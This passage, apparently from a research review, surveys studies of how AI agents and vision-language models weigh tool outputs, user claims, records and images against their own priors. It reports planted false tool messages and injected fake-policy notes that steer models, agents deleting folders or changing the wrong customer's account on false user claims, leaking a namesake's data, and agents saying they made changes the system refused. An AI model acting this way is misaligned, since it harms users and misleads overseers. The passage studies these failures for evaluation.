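In the tests described so far, the model's own answer came from memory or calculation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, tested answers based on images. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, photographs of a known object along with a message in place of an object detector's output. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

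When the message reported that the detector had found the object, the probability averaged 0.993. When the message falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 0.142. An instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised this probability only to 0.461.

A drop this large would be justified only if the detector almost never missed anything. Suppose that before reading the message, the model was 95% sure the object was present, and that the detector never reports an object that is absent. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to 0.142 only if the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 objects that are present. If it misses 1 in 10, the probability should be about 0.66.

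Real tool errors misled the model less often than the planted message did. Liu and colleagues also looked at ordinary runs, in which the model used tools such as text recognition, object detection and cropping. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before a tool returned a wrong output, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (14%). This rate is rough, because another model judged whether the outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its judgments disagreed on 35% of the calls. Many of the real errors may also have had little bearing on the question, whereas the planted message directly contradicted what the model was asked about.

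Of the 15,782 calls in these runs, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one. The rest did not change whether the model was right. The researchers therefore built ToolGate, a small classifier that reads the text of the run so far and blocks calls that seem unlikely to help. It cut calls per question from 2.73 to about 1. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5% when they had trained the classifier on similar tasks, and to 71.2% when they had not.

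Most of the calls ToolGate removed would not have changed whether the answer was right, so it mainly improves efficiency. Asking the model itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile worked much worse, with 5.88 calls per question and accuracy falling to 60%.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose mathematics models ignored correct program output. The table compares how often models in each study accepted false tool results and how often they ignored correct ones.

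| Study | Adopted a false result | Discarded a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, code executor, six models | 39% of problems they could solve alone | At most about 1.4% of problems they could not |
| Yang and colleagues, web search, six models | 67% of questions they could answer alone | At most about 12% of questions they could not |
| Wu and colleagues, edited documents, six models | 31% to 63% of cases where the model was right | 4% to 7% of cases where the document was right |
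| Soni, invented lookup values, 17 of 19 models | Not tested | 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks |
| Xu and colleagues, code in mathematics | Not tested | At least 15% of wrong answers |

The upper limits for the first two rows follow from accuracy with working tools. The six models solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems with a working code executor and 86% alone. Even if every remaining error came from a model keeping its own wrong answer, this would have happened on about 1.4% of the problems the models could not solve alone. In the studies that measured both errors, models therefore adopted false tool results more often than they kept their own wrong answers over correct results.

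Part of the apparent disagreement comes from how Xu and colleagues selected their cases. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, and on 100 of them a correct program output contradicts its reasoning. It follows the program on 70 and ignores it on 30. If it makes another 170 errors for unrelated reasons, ignored outputs account for 30 of its 200 errors, or 15%. But the model still followed the program in 70% of the conflicts, and it might do the same when the program is wrong. A model can therefore adopt false results at a high rate and still make a noticeable share of its errors by ignoring correct ones.

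Selection may not be the whole explanation. The models in Xu and colleagues' study had often just reasoned out their answers, and a model may be more likely to keep an answer it has just worked out than one it recalled. No study here has tested this by comparing reasoned and recalled answers to the same question. The indirect evidence is mixed. Qwen3-235B adopted plausible false code output 38% of the time in its standard version and 19% in its thinking version, but the two versions also differ in training. The thinking models that worked out the correct value and then reported the false one show that fresh reasoning does not reliably prevent the error.

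Differences between models are better established, since Yang and colleagues gave all 14 the same problems. With the code executor, override rates ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. But Muse Glimmer 30B's rate was 59.1% with web search, so a model that resists false results from one tool may still accept them from another.

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models in that study generally adopted fewer false values, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) found the opposite trend among small models classifying research papers by subject. The tool was a graph neural network, a separate model that predicts a paper's subject from its citation links. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the tool's prediction 60% of the time, while one with 7 billion agreed 98% of the time.

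Poor judgment does not fully explain this greater agreement. The tool was right more often than the 7-billion-parameter model working alone (71% against 42% on the easiest group of papers), and the smallest model mostly lost accuracy when it departed from the tool's output. The prompt also told the agents to consult the tool. However, in 83% of cases the larger model made only one tool call, so it never looked at a second output designed to flag likely mistakes.

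Training for tool use might also make models more or less likely to accept false results. When Yang and colleagues trained three models on successful runs with correct search results, adoption of false values rose by 12 points in one, fell by 6 in another and showed no clear change in the third. Their experiment didn't test reinforcement learning with code, which Xu and colleagues' models had received. No one has separated the effect of that training from the effect of the prompt. The prompt for two of Xu and colleagues' models described program output as "only auxiliary", while Yang and colleagues told their models to use the tool.

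Agents in the main corruption tests also had no information about how often the tool was wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) removed this uncertainty in 324 decision problems about unreliable partners by stating in the prompt how the partner behaved and what each action cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the problems. Six other models did so in 57% to 82%, and they often paid for checks that were not worth their cost. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of the 32 cases where it should have bought none. Of the 108 unnecessary checks across all the models, 61 could not have improved any later decision.

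## User statements that contradict records

An agent also hears claims from the person it works for. Suppose the laptop customer says the purchase was 10 days ago, but the order record shows 20. The shop's limit is 14 days, so the refund depends on which date is right. The agent has no prior knowledge of the date, so the conflict is between two sources in its context.

When a customer disputes a date in a record, a clerk may have typed the wrong day, or the customer may be mistaken or lying. Both dates may also be right, if the record shows the date of payment and the customer is counting from delivery. The agent can try to resolve the conflict by checking another record, such as the delivery date, or by asking the customer. If the action is reversible, the agent can also go ahead and tell the customer what it assumed.

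### What a request takes for granted

A *presupposition* is a claim that a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. A request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one such reservation exists. Listeners who didn't know about the reservation normally accept that it exists and carry on, which linguists call *accommodation*. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use accommodation to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

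The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1979 that a listener supplies a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote Lewis and apply this idea to agents that change records. They argue that a tool result can serve as the objection for an agent.

Their standard for when an agent may act uses two sets. Let σ be all the situations that fit what the agent has observed, and φ all the situations in which a given claim is true. An action a is *licensed* if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions:

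- **Settled** (σ ⊆ φ): the claim is true in every situation that fits the observations.
- **Resolved** (φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ): the agent raised the claim with the user as an open question (Qₐ), and the user then confirmed it or told the agent to go ahead anyway (Vₐ).
- **Disclosed** (φ ∈ Dₐ): the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts" and adds that it is empty. The standard treats this stated claim like a presupposed one. If the folder's record shows an item count of 0, the claim is settled and the agent may delete the folder. If the count is 1, the folder is not empty in any situation in σ, so the record refutes the claim. The agent may still delete the folder if it reports the item and the user says to go ahead. If the deletion is reversible, the agent may instead delete the folder first and then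 report the item.

The user's answer can therefore correct a wrong record. This makes sense when the folder belongs to the user, but less sense when the action needs someone else's permission. Zhao and colleagues do not study claims about ownership or authority.

The standard is also strict, because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a problem is. If one name in 1,000 matched two reservations, and the first one shown were wrong half the time, an agent that always asked would ask 2,000 questions to prevent one mistake. That may be worthwhile before an irreversible cancellation, but not before a trivial change.

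An agent's caution also depends on its tools. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup available to an agent returns the same results whether one reservation exists or two, the agent is equally likely to act without asking in both cases, because it chooses each step from what it has seen so far. For the same reason, an instruction to be careful makes the agent less likely to act without asking by the same amount in both cases.

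### A false claim about a folder and a false claim about a second record

The researchers tested the standard with two sets of 16 tasks. In one set, the user asked for an irreversible action on a record, such as deleting a folder, and said that nothing belonged to it. In the other, the user named a record, such as Sophia Silva's reservation, and sometimes added "There is only one". The tool results confirmed the claim, refuted it with a count, or refuted it with a list of the items or records.

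The table shows how often agents carried out the action. It covers agents that reliably acted when there was no obstacle (27 for the first set and 18 for the second). All use models older than the newest Claude and GPT releases.

| Request | No contradicting record (%) | Contradicting record counted (%) | Contradicting record listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 83 | 67 | 69 |
| Delete the folder, "It is empty" | 95 | 28 | 29 |
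| Cancel the reservation | 97 | 65 | 24 |
| Cancel the reservation, "There is only one" | 98 | 78 | 33 |

Agents deleted the folder in 28% of runs when the user said it was empty and the count showed otherwise, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about its contents. A user who simply asks for a deletion may want the contents gone too, so the 67% is not an error rate. The 28% is closer to one, because the tool result showed that the user's reason for the deletion was false.

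Agents seem to have used the claim to decide what to check. They opened the contents in 42% of runs when the user made the false claim and in 13% when the user didn't. They also acted more often when the folder really was empty. Four of the 27 agents never acted on a false claim that a count refuted, while MiniMax M2.1 acted on such claims 79% of the time.

The claim "There is only one" had the opposite effect, raising the rate of acting from 65% to 78%. Over all 31 agents that ran both sets, the rise was 7 points and could be due to chance. Some agents changed a lot. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without the claim and 5% with it, and its rate of acting rose from 9% to 95%. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, which was not among the 18, fell from 81% to 29%.

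Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record without checking unless that record is in view. This fits the results, but the two sets of tasks also differ in subject and wording. Deleting a folder that isn't empty definitely goes against what the user said, whereas the reservation in view may be the one the user meant. The position of the count, at least, doesn't explain the difference, because agents still acted far more often on a count than on a listing when the researchers moved the count onto the reservation's own record, as in the folder tasks.

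Without any added claim, the 36 earlier agents acted on a counted second reservation 54% of the time. The rate was 8% in runs where the agent had opened the second record and 74% in the others. More careful agents may open more records, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening the record prevents the mistake. A test within one model gives some further support. When the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b was raised from low to high, it opened the record 95% of the time instead of 8%, and its rate of acting fell from 95% to 3%.

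When the researchers gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, those that had held back acted more often. However, agents rarely disclosed the other record. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned it in at most half of those runs.

The newest models the team tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better. They never acted on a claim that a count or listing contradicted, and always acted on true claims. But when the search returned only the first of two matches and didn't indicate that there was another, they acted on the claim in 93% to 100% of runs.

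### Two customers with the same name

To test how a hidden match could affect customer service, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024. Tau-bench simulates the databases of a shop and an airline, and a language model plays the customer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes tau-bench as comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the task should produce. It therefore measures whether the agent made the right changes.

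One of the shop's tools finds a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. The released tasks can't expose this weakness, because no two of the benchmark's 500 customers have the same name and zip code. Comparing databases also wouldn't reveal that an agent had read one customer's address to another.

The researchers took 87 of the shop's tasks and gave each requester a namesake with the same zip code but a different street and different orders. They then had 13 earlier agents run the tasks with several versions of the lookup. The simulated customer knew the requester's street and would give it if asked. The complete and masked versions both return every match, but the masked version hides part of each house number.

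| Lookup | Changed the wrong account (%) | Revealed the namesake's data (%) | Completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no namesake | – | – | 66.0 |
| Original, namesake first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
| Original, namesake second | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| Complete | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

When the original lookup returned a namesake's account instead of the requester's, agents changed that account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. The lookup gave no sign of a second customer with the same name, but the account held none of the orders the requester asked about. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made the same mistake in 18 of 80 conversations, but never with the complete lookup.

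Showing every match created a privacy problem, because agents read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. With the masked lookup, agents often asked the requester to choose between two partly hidden addresses, and so named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where the researchers could test for it.

The street check moves the comparison to the server. If two customers match, the tool returns neither account, only a message that a street address is required. It returns an account only when the street the customer gives matches one on file. The agent therefore never receives the other customer's data, so the zeros in the table follow from the design. The experiment also showed that the extra question didn't reduce completion.

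That result depends on an honest customer who knows the street. Anyone else who knows the address could also pass, so the check doesn't replace authentication. The kind of lookup that caused the problem also seems rare outside benchmarks. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, only four clearly returned just the first of several matching records, and three of those were in benchmarks. Many real tools cut off their results without any notice, but nearly all of these return at least ten records, enough to show both customers.

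### False suggestions from users and from tools

A user can also be wrong about how to do a task. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi et al., 2025) added misleading suggestions to 197 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests models on multi-step work with simulated software. A *user-sourced assertion* was a sentence in the user's message claiming that an unsuitable operation would do the job. A *function-sourced assertion* was a note in a tool's output that presented an unsuitable next step as company policy.

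The compliance rate is the share of tasks in which the model called the suggested function in the same turn. The table covers 11 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the suggestion | Average compliance (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User, confident wording | 36.3 | 28.4–47.5 |
| User, hedged wording | 27.7 | 21.3–41.3 |
| Note in a tool's output | 27.8 | 17.3–41.1 |

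Hedging made users less persuasive, as it did in the tests of short false statements that didn't involve agents. The comparison between users and tools is less informative. The notes appeared only in tasks that changed data, and only if the agent had first called the right tool at the right point, but the rates seem to cover all 197 tasks. They may therefore understate how often models follow a note they see. The measure also counts calls that a model would have made without any suggestion.

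In each model's worst condition, the suggestions lowered task success by an average of 16.9 points. Waqas and colleagues conclude that compliance and task success are largely separate, because models that complied more did not always lose more accuracy. In the tests of tool notes, however, the two were clearly related. Models had complied in 57% of the tasks that went from success to failure and in 15% of those that still succeeded. Compliance in the successful tasks is also a concern, because a test that scores only the final state would not detect the unnecessary operations.

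### Missing files, unrecorded approvals and contradicted documentation

Sometimes a user's claim conflicts with the absence of a record. The benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, set in a simulated company with ten business systems, includes several such cases. The team ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Code flagged possible violations and a person reviewed them.

In two tasks, a customer asks the agent to confirm that a note or file has arrived, but nothing has arrived. Nine of the 19 models confirmed the arrival in one of these tasks. The customer may well have sent the file, but the agent had no basis for saying that the company had it.

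In another task, the company's handbook requires Finance to approve refunds and the approval to be recorded in Jira, the company's issue tracker. The user writes that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning but nobody has recorded it yet, and tells the agent to confirm the refund to the customer. The missing record doesn't contradict this account, which may be true. But the policy requires a recorded approval, so the agent should not confirm the refund, however believable the user is. Sadon and colleagues don't report a separate result for this task, or for one in which a user wrongly says that an employee was terminated and asks the agent to confirm it.

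Across all 41 tasks, 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained a violation. False claims were the most common violation, but in most of them the agent said it had made a change that the system had refused, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents side with users.

In coding, the conflicting record can be a project's own documentation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and coding software. Each was given a small repository and a user who insisted on something the documentation contradicted. The test counted how often, in six replies per combination, the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Following the user but pointing out the conflict did not count as a failure, which is sensible because documentation goes out of date and the user may know better.

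Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently accepted a user statement that contradicted the records, whereas Codex always did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six replies in OpenCode, an alternative harness, but in only three of six in Google's Gemini CLI. The surrounding software may therefore matter, though with only six replies each, the difference could easily be chance. Even a system that never did this in six replies could have a true failure rate of up to about 39%.

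### Deference or failure to look

An agent that acts on a user's false claim may not have checked the record, may have given the claim more weight than the record, or may have detected the conflict but treated the instruction as still applicable. These causes need different remedies, since a better search tool won't help an agent that already reads the record but disregards it.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) offers a useful test for the first cause. A model's answer should stay the same if only the user's pressure increases, and it should change if only the evidence changes. The first condition suits pressure that carries no information, such as a claim of authority that the agent can't verify, but not a statement like "It is empty", which is information about what the user wants and should affect what the agent does.

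Showing agents the records helps identify the second cause. In the reservation tasks with "There is only one", agents acted 78% of the time when given a count of the reservations and 33% of the time when both were listed. Many of the errors therefore arose because agents had not seen the second record. With both records listed, the user's claim raised the rate by only 9 percentage points, which could be chance, so there is little evidence that agents believed the user over two visible records.

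The folder tasks look different, because listing the item didn't reduce the 28% rate. In a separate test, 29 of the 31 agents usually reported the count correctly when asked for it, so they could generally read the evidence. But they may have deleted the folder because they believed the user or because they thought one item didn't matter. Asking the agent afterwards whether the folder was empty would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could also put the same false claim in a log file. If agents acted on it less often there, the user's authority would be part of the cause.

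Deference to the user can also cause a model not to check the records. GLM-4.7 usually opened the second reservation until the user said there was only one. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a similar failure, in which an agent accepts a user's description of a device instead of running an available diagnostic tool.

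Measuring deference itself requires cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on both kinds of question and calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, F is the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way to right users 90% of the time and wrong users 50% of the time has a d′ of 1.28, as does a model with rates of 50% and 10%. The first model gives way far more readily, but both distinguish right users from wrong ones equally well.

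The two GPT-6 models tested had scores of 1.5 to 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of cases whether the user was right or wrong. Repeating or strengthening a challenge usually had little effect beyond that of the first. But each challenge gives a model another chance to give way, which may be why *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found more agreement with users as the number of turns and rounds of feedback grew.

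Basta and colleagues then put similar pressure on the same models acting as customer-service agents. The agents could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models made no unauthorized changes in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the authorized ones. Llama 3.3 70B was among the five, although it had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure. Ministral 3B, the main exception, made 58 unauthorized changes, 45 of them after the user claimed some kind of authority.

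A model's readiness to agree with a user in conversation was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would break this rule. But the system message stated the result of the identity check in every conversation, and under the policy that result was decisive. The agents never had to find the record or decide which source to trust, as they would with the second reservation or the laptop's purchase date.

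## Images that contradict what a model expects to see

Suppose a customer sends a shop's agent a photo of the underside of a laptop. Laptops of this kind have four rubber feet, but the photo shows three. If the agent reports four, it may have failed to see that a foot was missing, or it may have seen this and still given the usual number. A closer photo might help in the first case but not the second. Agents that read screenshots face the same problem.

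### How an image reaches the model

In most vision-language models, a network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A further step converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's text tokens and join the question in one sequence. Attention heads can then carry information from an image token to the last token, as they do from a text token.

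If the photo showed all four feet, the agent could answer "four" correctly without using the photo at all. A correct answer can come from the relevant part of the picture, from other parts such as the background, or from training alone. *Evidence-RL* (2026) offers a test for this. It replaces the image tokens of the relevant region with an average of neighboring tokens and measures s, the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer. It then does the same to other regions of equal size and calculates

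m = tanh[(s for the relevant region − mean s for the others) ÷ (standard deviation of s for the others + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If m is clearly positive, the answer depends more on the relevant region than on the rest of the picture. Most researchers use a simpler approach and alter the picture so that the usual answer is wrong.

### Counting in altered pictures

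In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five identified the subjects and counted correctly in 66 ordinary images. The researchers then made changes such as adding a leg to an animal, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a piece from a chessboard. Average accuracy on the altered images was 17%, and 76% of the answers matched the usual count. The models counted the legs of three-legged birds correctly about 1% of the time.

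Recognizing the subject seems to have contributed to these errors. Accuracy rose by 21 points when the team masked the background, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the image. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the model's reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. Models may reason longer about harder images, so the decline doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors.

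Some of these tasks are difficult even without a misleading prior. A model might miscount 31 chess pieces because there are so many. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) therefore kept most counts small in *CounterCount*. They generated 554 pairs of pictures and checked each pair by hand. The pictures in a pair differ in one count. For example, one shows a rabbit with two ears and the other shows the same rabbit with four. Models chose from four options, which always included the usual count and the altered one.

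| | Ordinary pictures (% correct) | Altered pictures (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |

The human figures are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so one person would probably make more mistakes. The people had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, which may have led them to expect alterations. That expectation can't explain much of the gap between people and models, because warning the models about altered pictures helped them only slightly.

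Models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up about 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong option at random. Models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the edit had removed something, as with the laptop's missing foot, and 22% to 36% of the time when it had added something.

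Results also varied by subject, with models giving the usual count for 73% of altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures but only 9% of altered pictures of buildings. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger prior is harder to displace, since insects reliably have six legs while real cottages vary in their number of chimneys. But legs are also thinner and more numerous than chimneys, which may make them harder to count.

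Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several changes to see what would reduce the errors:

| Change | Accuracy on altered pictures (points) | Answers giving the usual count (points) | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question | Almost none | Almost none | 16 |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
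| Let the model reason first | +3.8 | −3.2 | 4 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | +3.3 | −4.0 | 14 |

The first two rows suggest that models give the usual count because of the picture rather than the subject's name in the question. None of the changes brought the models close to human performance.

Newer models did better than those of 2025 only in some cases. The best open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from mid-2026, scored lower. The study ran all of these tests with reasoning switched off and tested reasoning on only four open models, so the scores may understate how well the closed models do in products that let them reason. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

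### Whether a closer view helps

An agent can often crop or enlarge part of a picture before answering. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this with the benchmark PriVE-Bench. Its altered pictures cover missing parts, counts, fashion logos, features of common objects, and brain scans in which the tumor region comes from a different type of scan. The researchers put the usual fact before the question in the prompts and turned reasoning off wherever possible.

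The last two columns show how accuracy on the altered pictures changed when the model received either a crop of the relevant region or the full picture with an enlarged panel.

| Model | Ordinary (%) | Altered (%) | Crop (points) | Enlarged panel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
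| Qwen3-VL 32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Closer views helped both closed models and generally hurt the open ones. For InternVL3.5 38B, answers that followed the prior fell by 2.8 points with the closer view, but unclear or off-target answers rose by 8.5. The researchers prepared the views around regions they already knew to be relevant, so an agent that had to find the region itself might benefit less.

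The effect also depended on the type of question. Averaged over the models, crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. For counting, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Showing the ordinary picture next to the altered one raised counting accuracy by 12.1 points but lowered accuracy on missing parts by 17.4 points. It's therefore hard to predict whether a catalog photo would help the shop's agent notice the missing foot.

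### When the picture overrides the prior

Studies of color have mostly found the opposite problem, with the picture overriding the model's prior knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a set of pictures in which everyday objects have unusual colors or relative sizes, and found that this happened often.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with two kinds of question about the color pictures. If the picture shows a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red". The models answered the "here" question correctly at least 86% of the time. On the "usually" question, accuracy fell from over 91% with an ordinary picture to between 18% and 56% with a recolored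 one, as models reported the color in the picture instead.

To find out which attention heads were involved, the researchers swapped each head's output at the last token between the two questions. They then set the heads that most strongly affected the choice to zero. Between 68% and 96% of the correct "usually" answers switched to the color in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers switched to the usual color. They conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small group of heads in late layers to bring in prior knowledge.

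That conclusion depends partly on how the team searched for the heads. Comparing "here" with "usually" may pick out heads that respond to the wording of the question. When the team instead kept the question the same and compared two pictures, removing the heads it found changed up to 41% of the "here" answers. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, removing them changed more "here" answers than "usually" answers. These models therefore also have heads that matter more for reporting the picture than for recalling the prior.

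In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended their text-only work on competing answers by adding pictures of strange scenes. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, and the model had to continue "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, Gemma 3 12B gave "moon" a probability of nearly 100%. With it, "moon" fell to 0.02% and "sun" rose to 44%. Across all the pictures, the usual answer beat the one shown only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma 3.

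The 20 attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT that most favored the picture's answer gave about 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for the 20 that most favored the usual answer. When the researchers reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text, LLaVA-NeXT favored the usual answer up to 74% of the time and Gemma 3 up to 83%. Reducing the first group's attention to the image did not affect accuracy on a standard test of whether objects are present, so the models don't seem to need these heads for ordinary vision.

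### Why color and counting give different results

One reason is that color is easier to read from a picture than a count. Many patches of a blue strawberry are blue, but to count legs, a model has to find each one and keep a tally. PriVE-Bench tested the same models on counts and on features of common objects, which can include color. On altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.0% for counts and 53.9% for common objects. GPT-5 scored 15.1% on counts and 85.1% on common objects. However, the two categories also differed in their objects and questions, and GPT-5 did worse on ordinary pictures of the common objects (72.6%) than on altered ones.

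By Bayes' rule, a less reliable reading of an image should have less influence on the answer. Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and a model's first impression is "five" for 90% of those pictures and 5% of pictures showing four legs. When the impression is "five", the probability that the picture shows five legs is only about 2%. Suppose also that one strawberry picture in 1,000 shows a blue strawberry, and the impression is "blue" for 99% of those pictures and 0.01% of pictures showing a red one. When the impression is "blue", the probability that the strawberry is blue is about 91%. A careful observer could therefore accept that the strawberry is blue but doubt that the dog has five legs.

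This defense is weaker once the model is warned that some pictures are altered. If one dog picture in ten had a fifth leg, the same impression would raise the probability of five legs to 67%, and the observer should answer "five". The models in CounterCount received such a warning and improved by only 4.3 points. Either their impression of the count is much less reliable than in this example, or they give the prior too much weight.

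A question's wording affects which answers count as errors. A model that always answered from the picture would do well on CounterCount and badly on "What color is a strawberry usually?" But wording can't explain the whole difference, because the models reported unusual colors correctly when asked about the picture. The wording may have made the PriVE-Bench results worse, since those prompts stated the usual fact first.

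The choice of examples also matters, mainly for the studies of attention heads. Lietzow and colleagues analyzed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467. This excluded every case in which the model answered the "here" question from its prior instead of the picture, the kind of error the counting studies found. Ortu and colleagues left out cases where the model already favored the picture's answer without seeing the picture. To represent that answer, they also used whichever suitable word the model favored most after seeing the picture, which gave the picture's answer a small advantage.

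The color results don't depend on this selection, because the 86% figure for the "here" question covers all the pictures. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, also kept all 493 of their recolored pictures. Across the ten models, the color in the picture had a higher final score than the usual color 58% to 96% of the time.

### Failure to see and failure to use

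The errors alone don't show whether a model failed to see the evidence or failed to use it. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model that counted poorly would give varied wrong answers, so the high share of usual counts is evidence that the prior causes the errors. But an agent that can't see that the foot is missing also has good reason to guess four, so the usual count is the likely error in either case.

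Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the color in a picture from the model's activations a tenth of the way through the network. It scored above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did almost equally well whether the model went on to report the color in the picture or the object's usual color. This is good evidence that the models had encoded the color in the picture even when they answered wrongly, although a classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network is unable to use.

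The team therefore also ran models on recolored pictures while replacing the activations at one layer with those from the ordinary versions. Between 60% and 84% of answers switched from the color in the picture to the usual one, and the image tokens accounted for most or all of the effect. Replacing only the last token's activations at that layer changed almost nothing, so the color information was still spread across the image tokens. This shows that image tokens drive the answer when the model reports the picture correctly, but not that they hold enough usable information when the model is wrong.

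The evidence for counting is weaker. Two models gave the counted parts 20% and 35% more attention when they answered correctly than when they didn't. Raising attention to those parts adds no new information, so any answers it corrected must have depended on evidence the model already had. But the average gain was only 3.3 points, and the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which probably inflates the gain. Most of the counting errors could still happen because the models fail to see the parts correctly.

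Blurring the rest of the picture was meant to stop the model from using its prior knowledge while leaving the parts countable, but the shape of a leg can still reveal the animal. A cleaner test would show the same number of similar parts on an unfamiliar object. If the model still miscounted, it would be having trouble seeing or counting the parts.

False tool messages can also help show whether a model failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. In the object-detector test described earlier, a model that could see an object usually said it was absent after the detector falsely reported finding nothing, so the error came from how the model used the evidence. For the laptop, the shop could ask the agent to mark each foot on the photo before giving a number. An agent that marked three feet but reported four would have found the evidence and failed to use it. If it marked four, the cause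 of the error would be less clear, because the prior might have influenced the marking too.

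## Screens that contradict what an agent believes about the interface

Suppose the shop's agent has no database tool and issues refunds by clicking through the shop's admin website. It clicks "Refund" and then has to decide whether the refund went through. Its belief can come from four sources:

- The screenshot, a picture of the page.
- The page's text structure. This may be the document object model (DOM), the browser's full record of every element on the page, or the accessibility tree, a shorter version for screen readers.
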